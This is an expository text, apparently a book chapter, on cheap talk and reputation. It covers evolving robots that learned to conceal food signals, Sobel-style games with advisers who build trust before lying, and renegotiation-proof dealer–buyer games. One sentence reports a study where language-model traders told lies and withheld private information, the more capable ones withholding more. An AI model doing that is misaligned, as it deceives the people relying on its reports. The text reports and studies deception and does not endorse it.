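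Players who knew the table still earned more than the control group at every game length, although the evidence is modest for games longer than one round, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.09. They also earned far more than they would have by revealing everything they knew to a perfect opponent, so either they hid part of what they knew or their opponents failed to exploit all of it.

Another of Jacquemet and Koessler's games, where the informed player does best to reveal everything, provides evidence for the second explanation. The informed player's first move should have been enough for the opponent to identify the table, yet opponents chose the right response less often than they should have. They were too slow to act on reliable information, even though it came from a player who gained by using it openly. In the journal version, Jacquemet and Koessler (2013) conclude that payoffs don't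 always match the theory's numbers but do have the qualitative properties it predicts.

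## Robots that signal while competing for food

A robot that finds food and stays beside it gives away the food's location, just as Ann gave away where the goods were by going to them in the warehouse game. Between 2007 and 2011, researchers in Lausanne used such robots to study what happens to a signal over hundreds of generations when its senders compete with its receivers. The robots whose habits earned the most food passed those habits on, without any robot reasoning about its messages.

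### The arena

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) placed ten robots at random in a square arena three meters on a side, with a food source and a poison source near opposite corners. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the colored paper disc under each. A trial lasted 1,200 time steps, or one minute. A robot gained a point for every step at the food and lost a point for every step at the poison.

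Each robot could also light up a blue ring around its body, which the others could see with their cameras. Using the light didn't affect a robot's score directly, so it was cheap talk. But attracting other robots to the food could lower its score, because only eight fit around it and they sometimes pushed each other away. Once those places were full, competition for them was zero-sum.

A small neural network controlled each robot. The network's 11 inputs included the amounts of red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view, and its three outputs set the speeds of the two tracks and switched the robot's blue light on or off. The robot's 33 eight-bit genes set the strengths of the 33 connections between inputs and outputs.

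The population was 100 groups of ten robots. After ten trials, the researchers ranked all 1,000 robots by their own scores and bred the next generation from the top 20%. They recombined some of the genomes, flipped each bit with a probability of 1%, and assigned the offspring to new groups at random. They continued for 500 generations and repeated this 20 times, each time starting with random genes. They ran everything in a simulation that modeled the physics of real robots.

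### How the light became informative

In a first experiment, the researchers made every robot's light come on at random half the time, wherever it was. As the robots evolved to find food and stay there, they crowded around it, and from the third generation on there was more blue light near the food than elsewhere. After generation 9, the robots were significantly attracted to blue light.

To measure attraction, the researchers placed each robot near a stationary robot with its light on and recorded whether it approached or retreated. The score is the number of approaches minus retreats, divided by the number of tests. With random light, the score averaged 0.2, so approaches outnumbered retreats by 20 in every 100 tests.

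They also measured how much the light revealed about the food's location. At each step before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view from most to least blue light and noted which one contained the food. The uncertainty is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of steps in which the food was in the quarter ranked *i*. It is largest, at ln 4 or about 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in a quarter of any rank. The information index is (1.39 − *H*)/1.39, which runs from 0 to 1.

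In the second experiment, the robots' use of the light could also evolve. At first they lit up about half the time everywhere, and the index rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16. The index would have that value if the food were in the bluest quarter of a robot's view 52% of the time, instead of the 25% expected by chance, and equally often in each of the other three quarters. That was enough to bring competitors to the food, so robots that lit up less there had more offspring. The index fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

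The robots' attraction to the light, the closest thing they had to trust, lagged behind the quality of the signal. It rose until generation 36, by which time the index had been falling for 20 generations, then declined until about generation 200 but never disappeared. From generation 36 to the end, it averaged 0.06, less than a third of its level in the random-light experiment.

### Why the light never went out

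In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up more than half the time they were there. Blue light repelled 32.6% of the robots, while 36.1% were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

Mitri and colleagues explain this by how lighting up at the food and following the light affect each other. When the light is informative, other robots follow it, so a robot that lights up at the food attracts competitors. As the light becomes less informative, fewer robots follow it, so lighting up harms the robot less and selection against it weakens. Mutation keeps producing robots that light up, since each offspring has 264 bits with a 1% chance of flipping each, or about 2.6 new mutations on average. The population settles where weak selection removes robots that light up about as fast as mutation adds them.

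The evidence that selection weakened is modest. Selection against lighting up near the food should have been stronger when robots were more attracted to the light. The two were positively correlated, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

To test the role of mutation, the researchers cut mutation and recombination to a hundredth of their normal rates from generation 250. Robots lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but, somewhat unexpectedly, neither the information index nor the robots' attraction to the light fell significantly. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots had also become better at finding the food, so more of them crowded around it.

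Crowding makes it hard for robots to hide the food, because the amount of light in a place depends on how many robots are there and how often each one lights up. If robots are ten times as dense near the food as elsewhere, each would have to light up a tenth as often there just to make the light uninformative. Ann could hide what she knew by tossing a coin, but robots that light up at random still reveal the food because they have to gather there to eat.

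### Clones and strangers

An earlier study in the same arena, *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), varied how far the robots' interests overlapped. Some populations had groups of ten clones, and others had groups of ten unrelated robots. The researchers also let either the best 20% of individuals or all members of the best 20% of groups reproduce.

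Robots have a shared interest when they are clones or when selection acts on whole groups. A clone that pushes another away from the food gains no genetic advantage over it, because both carry the same genes. If whole groups reproduce together, a robot's offspring depend on the group's average score, so bringing the others to the food is worth some lost feeding time.

Each combination ran in 20 populations, with control populations whose lights didn't work. The percentages below, from Mitri's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), compare average scores with those of the controls.

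| | Best individuals reproduce | Best groups reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated robots** | Light mostly away from food; scores 4.7% lower | Reliable signals; higher scores |
| **Clones** | Reliable signals; higher scores | Reliable signals; higher scores |

In the three combinations with reliable signals, working lights raised scores by 7.1% to 16.7%. Floreano and colleagues copied evolved controllers into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

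Reliable signals meant different things in different populations. Among clones selected by group, robots in 12 populations lit up mainly near the food, and robots in the other eight mainly near the poison. Blue light attracted the robots in all 12 food-signaling populations and repelled them in seven of the other eight. Unlike Farrell and Rabin's listeners, who could start from the ordinary meaning of words, these robots had no language, and chance determined whether blue meant food or poison.

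Robots that signaled food scored about 260 points, compared with 197 for those that signaled poison. Even so, none of these populations switched in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have broken their communication. In the other two combinations with reliable signals, poison-signaling robots lit up at the poison only 18% and 24% of the time, compared with 82% among clones selected by group. Four of the poison-signaling populations in those two combinations later switched to signaling food.

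In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested five levels of relatedness. They used groups of eight robots, with room for only six at the food, and let the best individuals reproduce. They defined relatedness as the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. For example, a group with seven clones and one stranger has 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs of robots, and the two robots are clones of each other in 42 of them, so its relatedness is 0.75. Other mixtures gave 0.25 and 0.54, and they also tested 0 and 1, with 30 populations at each level.

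The light indicated where the food was more reliably as relatedness increased (a correlation of 0.58). Scores also rose with relatedness (0.64), but leveled off once relatedness passed 0.75. In control populations that couldn't see blue light, relatedness had no significant effect on scores, which suggests that relatedness raised scores through the signals.

The standard explanation is Hamilton's rule, under which an act that helps others at the actor's expense can spread if relatedness times the benefit to others exceeds the actor's loss. Suppose that lighting up gives other robots 100 extra steps at the food and takes 30 from the signaler. Selection then favors the light if relatedness is above 0.3. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes a related experiment in which robots pushed food tokens to a nest. Unrelated robots pushed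 small tokens they could move alone, while related ones gave up some of their own score to push large tokens together. Winfield considers the result quantitative confirmation of the rule.

How often robots lit up revealed little about their honesty. Overall light use did not correlate significantly with relatedness. Populations that used the light more scored higher when the robots were clones and lower when they were unrelated.

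The clones' light was also reliable although it cost nothing. *Maynard Smith revisited*, a 2025 paper on signaling and reinforcement learning, describes the handicap principle as the argument that signals must be costly to be honest. When Mitri and colleagues deducted 0.04 points for each step a robot spent with its light on, relatedness, reliability and scores were associated in much the same way as before.

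### Concealment or deception?

Floreano and colleagues described signaling by unrelated, individually selected robots as deceptive. They suggested that the robots lit up away from the food to keep competitors from crowding around it. Mitri revised this account in her thesis, writing that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information by suppressing the light.

The information index measures only how predictable the food's direction is, so a light that always pointed away from the food would score as high as one that always pointed toward it. The robots' lasting attraction to the light is better evidence of which way it led them, because selection should have favored avoiding the light if it had led them away from the food on average.

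However, the thesis also defines a deceptive signal as one that leaves receivers worse off than if they had never perceived it. The robots' signals arguably still fit that definition, because unrelated robots that could see blue light in the 2011 experiment scored significantly lower than those that couldn't.

The reason for this loss is not clear. Mitri attributes the lower scores in the earlier experiment to the 2.3% of robots with extreme responses to blue light, which scored close to zero. But even if these robots had earned nothing, they could have lowered the average by only about 2.3%, roughly half of the 4.7% loss. According to the 2011 paper, the light of blind robots accidentally revealed some information, which selection removed when robots could see. That explains why the sighted robots' light was less reliable, but not why blind robots scored higher, since they could not have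 used the information. Sighted robots may have wasted time following a nearly useless light, although none of the three papers reports measuring this.

### Inherited habits and memory

No robot in these experiments could base its trust in another robot on that robot's past signals. Its controller never changed during its life, its only memory was a rapidly fading trace of its last contact with food or poison, and it couldn't tell which robot a blue light came from. Attraction to the light declined because robots that followed it left fewer offspring. The number of generations this took therefore doesn't indicate how many lies a person or a program would tolerate from the same partner.

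Without memory, the robots could not retaliate against defectors as players can in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so honest signaling had to depend on shared genes. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) reports a similar result for helping. Over 500 generations, robots with no memory of the past evolved to help unrelated partners less often than they would by chance, but they often helped clones.

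Bacteria show a similar pattern. In a selection experiment published in 2015, *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, populations with lower relatedness evolved weaker quorum sensing, the exchange of chemical signals that bacteria use to coordinate. These populations grew less well in a medium where growth required quorum sensing, and a gene involved in making the signal was less active.

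Later robot studies have examined more closely where signals come from. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Bernard, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller in which one simulated agent, the sender, could perceive which of several sites held food and another had to reach it. The pairs came to rely on when the sender entered a shared zone and how long it stayed, although the sender could also have varied the strength of its signal. These cues began as by-products of the sender's movement. The pairs relied on signal strength only when the experimenters suppressed them.

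Shared interest doesn't guarantee that a signal will evolve. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) cites work by Scott-Phillips and colleagues showing that a state in which nobody signals or responds can be evolutionarily stable, even when communication would benefit both sides. This state is an evolutionary counterpart to a babbling equilibrium.

Even when foragers compete, revealing information about food does not always harm the one who reveals it. In a model of two competing foragers, *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) finds that signaling a discovery often eliminates equilibria in which both waste effort exploring, which raises their combined payoff by up to 20.9%. That gain depends on how the foragers respond to the signal, and it does not show that the finder would choose to send one.

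Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) warn in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* that when robots learn from each other after deployment, even a slight conflict between individual and group interests can lead to poor communication. Such robots often send their control settings to their neighbors, which spreads successful behavior much as inheritance does. Earlier experiments with this kind of learning found that robots may give up some of their own chances of survival to help those they share information with.

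*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) measured lying and withholding information separately among language-model traders with private information. More capable agents told fewer explicit lies but withheld slightly more. Both behaviors increased as the traders' information became more complex, and both were highest in the first round.

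## An adviser who may be an enemy

The robots in Lausanne could not remember who had misled them. A receiver with a memory can judge an adviser by its record, but that gives a dishonest adviser a reason to build a good record first. During the Second World War, German counterintelligence took over radio transmitters of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and used them to keep sending Moscow accurate and important information. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, suppose that the Germans wanted to preserve Moscow's trust so that they could mislead it at a key moment. The plan did not quite succeed because the network's captured leader warned Moscow, according to a working version of the paper (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016).

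*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who does not know an adviser's motives. The adviser may be a friend, who shares the receiver's interests, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver could believe everything a known friend said, but with a known enemy the game would be zero-sum and talk would be useless, as it was for Ann and Ben. When the receiver is unsure, even an enemy may give good advice for a while, because he has to sound like a friend to fool the receiver later.

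### Two rounds of advice

Nora has to guess a state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Victor knows the state and reports it to her, truthfully or not. She then picks a number *a* between 0 and 1, loses (*a* − state)² times the stake, and learns the true state. They do this twice, with a new state each time. The stake is 1 in the first round and *x* in the second. At first, Nora thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Victor is a friend and that he is otherwise an enemy. A friend always tells the truth, and an enemy gains whatever she loses.

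Her best choice is the probability she gives to the state being 1. If Victor reports 1 and she is 80% sure the report is true, she picks 0.8. Her loss per unit of stake is then 0.2² = 0.04 if the report is true and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is false.

The second round is the last, so an enemy lies in it whenever Nora's trust is above one half. If Victor told the truth in the first round, her trust in his second report therefore equals the probability *F* that he is a friend, and she loses *xF*² if he lies. If he lied in the first round, she knows he is an enemy, so she ignores him, picks 1/2 and loses *x*/4.

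In the first round, suppose an enemy lies with probability *p*. Nora's trust in the report is then 1 − 0.4*p*. If the report turns out to be true, Bayes' rule raises the probability that Victor is a friend from 0.6 to

*F* = 0.6/(1 − 0.4*p*).

An enemy who lies now earns (1 − 0.4*p*)² + *x*/4 over the two rounds. If he tells the truth now and lies later, he earns (0.4*p*)² + *xF*². Lying now therefore earns him 1 − 0.8*p* more in the first round and *x*(*F*² − 1/4) less in the second.

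If Nora expects an enemy to lie at once (*p* = 1), a true report convinces her that Victor is a friend. Lying now gains an enemy 0.2 and loses him 0.75*x*, so he lies at once if *x* is below about 0.27. If she expects an enemy to be honest at first (*p* = 0), she learns nothing from a true report and *F* stays at 0.6. Lying now gains him 1 and loses him 0.11*x*, so he waits if *x* is above about 9.1. Between these values he has to randomize between lying at once and waiting, because he would rather send a true report if Nora were sure that an enemy would lie at once, and would rather lie if she were sure that an enemy would wait.

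| Stake in second round | Chance that an enemy lies first | Trust in first report | Trust in second report, if the first was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 70% | 72% | 83% |
| 1.92 | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| 5 | 19% | 93% | 65% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 60% |

As the second stake rises, Nora can rely more on the first report, but she learns less about Victor when it proves true. With a second stake of 10, she is right to believe the first report completely and to think no better of him afterwards.

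Receivers who don't reason this way can do worse than if they had ignored the adviser. With a second stake of 1.92, Nora expects to lose 0.54 in total, while someone who ignored Victor and always picked 1/2 would lose 0.73. A face-value receiver would lose 1.17 on average, because an enemy would lie to it twice. A conditional believer would lose 0.77, because an enemy would be honest in the first round and lie in the second, so the believer would catch him only after the larger loss. Conditional believers did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the defectors there showed themselves in the first round.

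Sobel (2020) points out that deception does not require lying. An enemy's honest first report seems to be an example, since it can leave Nora with a higher opinion of him than he deserves.

An enemy may begin honestly even if the stakes don't rise. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example in which a board, such as a trade union club's, picks a chairman for each of five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 per term to the board. A more capable one is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite policy, which he may secretly prefer. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that he shares its aims, so it would choose the safe candidate if there were only one term.

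In one equilibrium over five terms, the board hires the abler candidate for at least the first four. If he is hostile, he still follows the board's policy for the first three terms to keep the job. He follows it with probability one half in the fourth and does as he likes in the last. Both types behave alike during the first three terms, so the board's opinion of him doesn't change. If he follows its policy in the fourth, the board's estimate of the probability that he shares its aims rises to one half. The board benefits from not knowing his type, because a hostile chairman who pretends to share its aims is more useful to it than the safe candidate.

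### Honest mistakes as cover

Nora can be sure that Victor is an enemy after one false report only because a friend in Sobel's model never makes mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers whose private information is sometimes wrong. An insider or market guru whose prediction fails can then claim an honest mistake, and can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

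A small variation on the example shows how much cover mistakes provide. Suppose a friend's reports are right 90% of the time. An enemy has equally good information but lies half the time, which makes his reports right half the time. After one false report, the probability that Victor is a friend falls from 60% to 23%, where before it fell to zero. Each correct report then multiplies the odds that he is a friend by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so after three in a row the probability is 64%, slightly higher than at the start. At that point he can afford another lie. (A real enemy would vary how often he lied. In Bénabou and Laroque's model, he sometimes tells the truth to build up his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.)

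Bénabou and Laroque conclude that when people can't easily verify whether an insider was truthful, the law may have to restrict insiders' trading. Such a rule reduces what an insider can gain by lying, though it doesn't help the public detect lies.

An institution known to lie some of the time can still keep the public's trust if its interests only partly conflict with the public's. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) describe a health agency that always wants people to take precautions, while people want to take them only when the risk of infection is high. Suppose the risk is high one third of the time. If the agency warns people whenever the risk is high, and also in just under half of the low-risk periods, a warning is still more likely to be true than false, so people heed it. They take precautions almost two thirds of the time, nearly twice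 as often as they would with an honest agency. The agency gains by being right just often enough, as Ann did when she chose her row at random.

Mathevet and colleagues show that a very patient agency can earn about this much by imitating an agency that issues false warnings at a fixed rate. In the equilibrium that is best for the agency, it lies in every low-risk period once its reputation is very high, and people still believe it. When its reputation is lower, it sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth. They cite an earlier result showing that the agency loses its reputation in the extremely long run.

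### Honest advisers who hold back

When some advisers may be dishonest, an honest one may also keep quiet to avoid being mistaken for one of them. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favored better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. The analyst might care about seeming soft only because officials would then stop listening to the analyst's other advice.

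One of Morris's examples is a financial adviser. Suppose Nora is deciding how much to invest in a stock that is equally likely to do well or badly, and Victor, her adviser, has a hint that is right three times out of four. If he is good, he wants what she wants, but if he is bad, he has surplus stock to unload and wants her to invest as much as possible, whatever the hint. She thinks he is good with probability 0.6. Her best investment, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the probability that the stock will do well. There are two rounds, with a different stock in each.

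In the last round, a good adviser reports his hint and a bad one always says "buy". If Victor's reputation is still 0.6, Nora invests 0.61 when he says "buy". She would invest 0.75 if she were certain he was good. So even a good adviser needs a good reputation for his advice to have its full effect.

If both rounds matter equally to a bad adviser, he also says "buy" every time in the first round. In that case, "don't buy" proves that Victor is good. If Victor says "buy" and the stock does badly, the probability that he is good falls from 60% to 27%. If he says "buy" and the stock does well, his advice was correct, but the probability still falls to 53%, because a bad adviser says "buy" more often than a good one.

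A good adviser with a favorable hint must therefore choose between helping Nora now and keeping her trust for later. In this example, the temptation to hide the hint is weak. By Morris's formulas, a good adviser can always report his hint in equilibrium unless the second decision matters more than about 15 times as much as the first. Morris also proves that if the second decision is important enough, the first round conveys no information. As good advisers avoid saying "buy", the word becomes more suspicious and "don't buy" becomes less informative, until even a bad adviser has no reason to say "buy". The loss is limited, though, because advice fails completely only when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

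Nora also benefits from watching Victor's record. A bad adviser may give less biased advice to protect his reputation, and Victor's first-round advice may help her judge him in the second round. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from silencing good advisers, depending on the model's parameters.

The silencing depends on Nora knowing which way a bad adviser would lean. Sobel's enemy wants her to be wrong in either direction, so no particular message makes Victor look like an enemy. Morris notes that in that case there is always an equilibrium in which a good adviser tells the truth. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, find that concern for reputation can also push unbiased experts the other way, so that they deliberately take an unpopular position.

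### How people respond to a good record

Ettinger and Jehiel tested a longer version of Sobel's game on 417 people, mostly students, in Paris. Each game had 20 rounds and the same rules and losses as Nora and Victor's, except that the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. In the standard sessions, 20% of the senders were computers that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's choice was from the true state. Each receiver played five games, with a randomly assigned sender in each, and learned after every round whether the message had been true.

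The table shows what should happen in the first five rounds if everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to. The last row shows the trust of someone who reasons more simply, assuming a human sender lies half the time in every round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a human sender who has not yet lied lies now | 48% | 46% | 39% | 20% | 100% |
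| Trust in the message if all earlier ones were true | 61% | 69% | 80% | 92% | 65% |
| Trust with the simpler reasoning | 60% | 67% | 75% | 83% | 90% |

A perfect reasoner becomes more trusting over the first four rounds and suddenly more cautious in the fifth, because a human sender who has been honest until then is certain to lie when the stake jumps. In theory, 14% of human senders should tell the truth four times and lie in the fifth round, but 28% did so in the experiment. These senders averaged 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier, although the two approaches should have earned the same in equilibrium.

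Receivers made this profitable by trusting too much in the fifth round. Among the senders with a clean record by then, people about to lie slightly outnumbered the computers, so trust should have been around 50%. Receivers' choices implied an average trust of about 71%, almost the same as in the fourth round. In the earlier rounds, they had been somewhat too suspicious.

The average combines two kinds of receiver. Of those who had seen four true messages, 57% followed the sender at least as closely in each round as in the one before, including the fifth. Another 24% followed more closely until the fourth round, then less closely in the fifth. Over the first five rounds, these more cautious receivers earned about 80 points more than the first group (695 against 615).

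After receivers had seen a lie, their choices implied that average trust fell to 52.5%, close to the 50% of a coin toss, and it hardly changed in later rounds. This was close to the correct response, since the computers never lied. Although receivers were good at recognizing an enemy after a lie, they were poor at anticipating one who had not lied yet.

Ettinger and Jehiel explain the results by supposing that three quarters of the players reasoned in the simpler way and one quarter reasoned fully. The experimenters had told receivers that human senders lied half the time on average. This was true over the whole game, but badly wrong for a sender who waited until the fifth round to lie. A receiver who applies the average to every round concludes after four true messages that the sender is 80% likely to be a computer.

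They chose the proportion of one quarter to fit the data, as they acknowledge, so some of the agreement is unsurprising. The mixture also implies average trust of about 80% in the fifth round, but receivers trusted less than that. Still, the same proportion accounts fairly well for other versions of the game. When only 10% of senders were computers, 25% of human senders still saved their first lie for the fifth round, although perfect reasoning predicts 7.5%. When the fifth round counted ten times as much, the share was 19%, lower than in the standard game. Perfect reasoning predicts almost the same share, 18%, but as a rise from the standard game.

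Neither explanation accounts for the results of a version that ended after the fifth round. Only 5% of human senders waited until the last round to lie, although in theory removing the later rounds should make no difference. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that people may have reasoned differently because the game was simpler.

The required number of lies in the standard game does not seem to explain the late lies. Human senders in that game had to tell between 9 and 11 lies over the 20 rounds and could choose only when to tell them. The 2016 version of the paper reports that senders behaved in roughly the same way when they could lie as often as they liked, and that very few of them never lied.

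Some receivers learned from being deceived once. In the last two games of the standard sessions, 30% of receivers who had met a sender with this tactic became more cautious in the fifth round, compared with 3% of those who had not. Receivers learned faster when they knew that human senders profited from their mistakes. The figures were then 60% and 17%, and the tactic earned senders no significant advantage from the third game on. These comparisons involve small groups.

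### Starting with small stakes

If Nora can decide how much is at stake in each round, she can limit her losses to an enemy. Suppose she has a fixed total to divide between two rounds. If she puts everything in one round, she expects to lose 0.24 of the total. Her best split is about 43% in the first round and 57% in the second, which cuts the expected loss to 0.185. With that much at stake in the first round, an enemy is tempted to lie early, so honest advice in that round gives her some reason to trust the adviser more.

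A very small first stake works less well. If the second stake is ten times the first, an enemy is always honest in the first round, so Nora learns nothing about him and expects to lose 0.218 of the total. Ettinger and Jehiel retell the story of Vincent, a waiter who persuaded the first guest in a large party to switch to a cheaper starter. That advice cost him little, and the party then trusted him when he recommended the most expensive wine.

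Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, work out how stakes should grow when the listener, rather than the adviser, has a hidden motive. In one of their examples, a manufacturer knows the state of demand and recommends a price to a retailer, who may want a different one. The manufacturer can start with small deliveries and increase them later. If the retailer ever departs from the recommendation, the manufacturer learns that it is biased and stops giving it useful information.

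In their model the state is again 0 or 1 and losses are squared distances, but a biased retailer's ideal price is higher than the manufacturer's by *b*. Following the recommendation costs a biased retailer *b*² times the current stake. It also secures truthful information for the next round, which is worth a quarter of the next stake, because without it the retailer would have to guess. The two balance if each stake is 4*b*² times the one before. The stakes therefore rise if *b* is greater than 1/2, and a larger bias calls for a smaller start and faster growth. Over four rounds, this rule divides the total as follows:

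| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.75 | 5% | 11% | 26% | 58% |
| *b* = 1 | 1% | 5% | 19% | 75% |

With this balance, a biased retailer sometimes departs from the recommendation and sometimes follows it. Each time the retailer follows it, the manufacturer's trust grows just enough to sustain honest communication at the next, larger stake. Atakan and colleagues prove that when the possible bias is large and the retailer's initial reputation is poor, the equilibrium that is best for both sides has stakes that rise in this way. Both sides also prefer to spread the total stakes over as many rounds as possible.

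The manufacturer gains nothing by exposing a biased retailer at the start. Before learning the state of demand, the manufacturer expects to do better by sharing what it knows than by sharing nothing, even if the retailer is biased. Gradual growth therefore protects a joint gain that exposure would destroy. Nora and an enemy have no joint gain to protect. Dividing the stakes reduces what the enemy can take from her, but it can't give him a reason to stay honest in the last round.

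## Forgiving an adviser who lies

Nora had to work out whether Victor was a friend or an enemy, but many advisers have motives that everyone knows. A car dealer wants to sell cars, so a customer who catches her lying learns nothing new about what she wants. He only has to decide whether to keep listening to her.

### Never believing her again

Clara sells used cars and offers one every month to Hugo, who runs a small rental firm. One car in three is good, and only Clara knows which ones. She calls the car good or bad, Hugo decides whether to buy it, and he then learns which it was. Clara earns 1 whenever he buys. Hugo earns 1 if he buys a good car or turns down a bad one, and 0 otherwise. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies this game for any share of good cars below one half.

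If they met only once, Clara would call every car good, so Hugo would ignore her and never buy. She would earn 0 and he would earn 2/3 on average, because two cars in three are bad. If she told the truth and he believed her, she would earn 1/3 and he would earn 1. Both would gain from honesty, but she would rather lie whenever the car is bad.

Suppose Hugo believes Clara until her first lie and then never buys from her again. This strategy is grim trigger, with babbling as the punishment. If the car is bad, lying earns Clara 1 now and nothing afterwards. Telling the truth earns her nothing now but preserves an average of 1/3 a month from next month on, which is worth δ/[3(1 − δ)]. She therefore tells the truth if δ is at least 3/4. More generally, if a share *g* of the cars is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + *g*). If only one car in ten is good, the threshold rises to about 0.91, because an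 honest dealer then sells very little.

If Clara is patient, this rule gives Hugo 1 every month, the most he could earn. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare it to the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you; fool me twice, shame on me." They point out that a parent who recites the proverb to a child doesn't want to carry out the threat.

Hugo has the same problem. Once Clara has lied, each of them earns 1/3 a month less under permanent distrust, and both would be better off if they agreed to forget the lie and start again. But if Clara expects him to agree, the threat of permanent distrust no longer deters her from lying. If he forgave every lie immediately, she would call every car good and he would buy them all. He would then earn 1/3 a month, half of what he gets by ignoring her.

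### A punishment worth carrying out

In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a test for threats of this kind. An equilibrium of a repeated game prescribes how play continues after every possible history. It is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of these continuations is strictly better for both players than another. Hugo's rule fails the test because the continuation after a lie gives Clara 0 and Hugo 2/3, while the one before it gives Clara 1/3 and Hugo 1.

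Eric van Damme showed in the same year that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can pass the test. Suppose Susan and Roberto each earn 7 when both work hard. If Roberto slacks for a month, he must work hard the next month while Susan slacks, and then both return to high effort. Susan earns 8 during his month of penance, so she doesn't want to skip it. Roberto gains 1 by cheating and then earns 5 instead of 7, which deters him if δ is at least 1/2. The same condition makes him willing to do the penance, since refusing only postpones it.

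Hugo has no such punishment. To pass the test, he would have to earn at least as much while punishing Clara as he does from honest trade, which already earns him the maximum of 1 a month. He can earn that much only if Clara tells the truth and he acts on it. But if he acts on whatever she says while he is supposed to be punishing her, she can call every car good and sell one every month.

Kivinen and Kuzmics's main theorem extends this argument to payoffs close to the maximum. They prove that there is a fixed amount η > 0 such that every weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium leaves the receiver at least η short of his best payoff. For Hugo, η is 1/6. More patience doesn't reduce the shortfall.

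The theorem requires the receiver to have a single best action in each state, different from his best action in every other state. It also requires some conflict of interest, meaning that with positive probability the sender would prefer one of the receiver's other best actions to the one that fits the true state. The first condition matters because a receiver with two equally good actions might be able to punish the sender, without lowering his own payoff, by choosing the one that hurts her. Kivinen and Kuzmics give an example in which he gets his best payoff after all.

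### What the adviser gets in return

Hugo can still get lasting honesty from Clara if he gives up part of the gain. In Kivinen and Kuzmics's solution, he sometimes buys a car that Clara has told him is bad. Play has a normal phase and two punishment phases, one for each player. The table gives a numerical example with average monthly payoffs, and includes permanent distrust for comparison.

| | Clara says | Hugo buys | Clara earns | Hugo earns |
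|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal phase** | The truth | Every "good" car and 30% of "bad" ones | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| **After Clara lies** | The truth | Half the "good" cars and no "bad" ones | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| **After Hugo refuses a car he should buy** | "Good" every time | Every car | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| **Permanent distrust** | Anything | Nothing | 0 | 0.67 |

If Clara lies, Hugo punishes her by buying less for a while. He misses some good cars but no longer has to buy any bad ones. He earns slightly more than in the normal phase, so he has no reason to cut the punishment short. Clara could keep lying, but each lie would restart the punishment and she would average only 0.50. If she is patient enough, she tells the truth until the normal phase resumes and she is back at 0.53. Hugo still believes her throughout the punishment and uses her warnings.

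Hugo also needs a deterrent, because every time Clara admits that a car is bad, he is tempted to turn it down. If he refuses one he was supposed to buy, she calls every car good for a while, and he is supposed to buy them all. He could earn 0.67 by refusing them, but that would prolong the punishment, and if he is patient, he would rather get back to earning 0.80.

The share of "bad" cars he buys in the normal phase can be anything between a quarter and a half. Above a half, he would do better to ignore Clara. Below a quarter, she earns so little in the normal phase, and he earns so much, that she would do at least as well by lying throughout any punishment he was willing to carry out.

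Clara and Hugo can also reach the same payoffs if she calls 30% of the bad cars good and he buys every car she calls good, even though he knows she exaggerates. The health agency that issued false warnings in some low-risk periods kept the public's trust in much the same way.

Kivinen and Kuzmics find a similar compromise in the model of Sally and her employer. Suppose her bias is 0.3 and her ability is 0.5, so he prefers a job of difficulty 0.5 and she prefers 0.8. With this bias, nothing she tells him in a single meeting is credible. If they are patient, she can report her ability truthfully every time, provided he gives her a somewhat harder job than he would like. In any renegotiation-proof equilibrium that cannot be improved for both of them, he sets the difficulty no higher than 0.65, halfway between their preferences. If she exaggerates, he caps the difficulty of her jobs for a while,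 which hurts her more than him. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that equilibria of this kind exist for every bias between 0 and 1.

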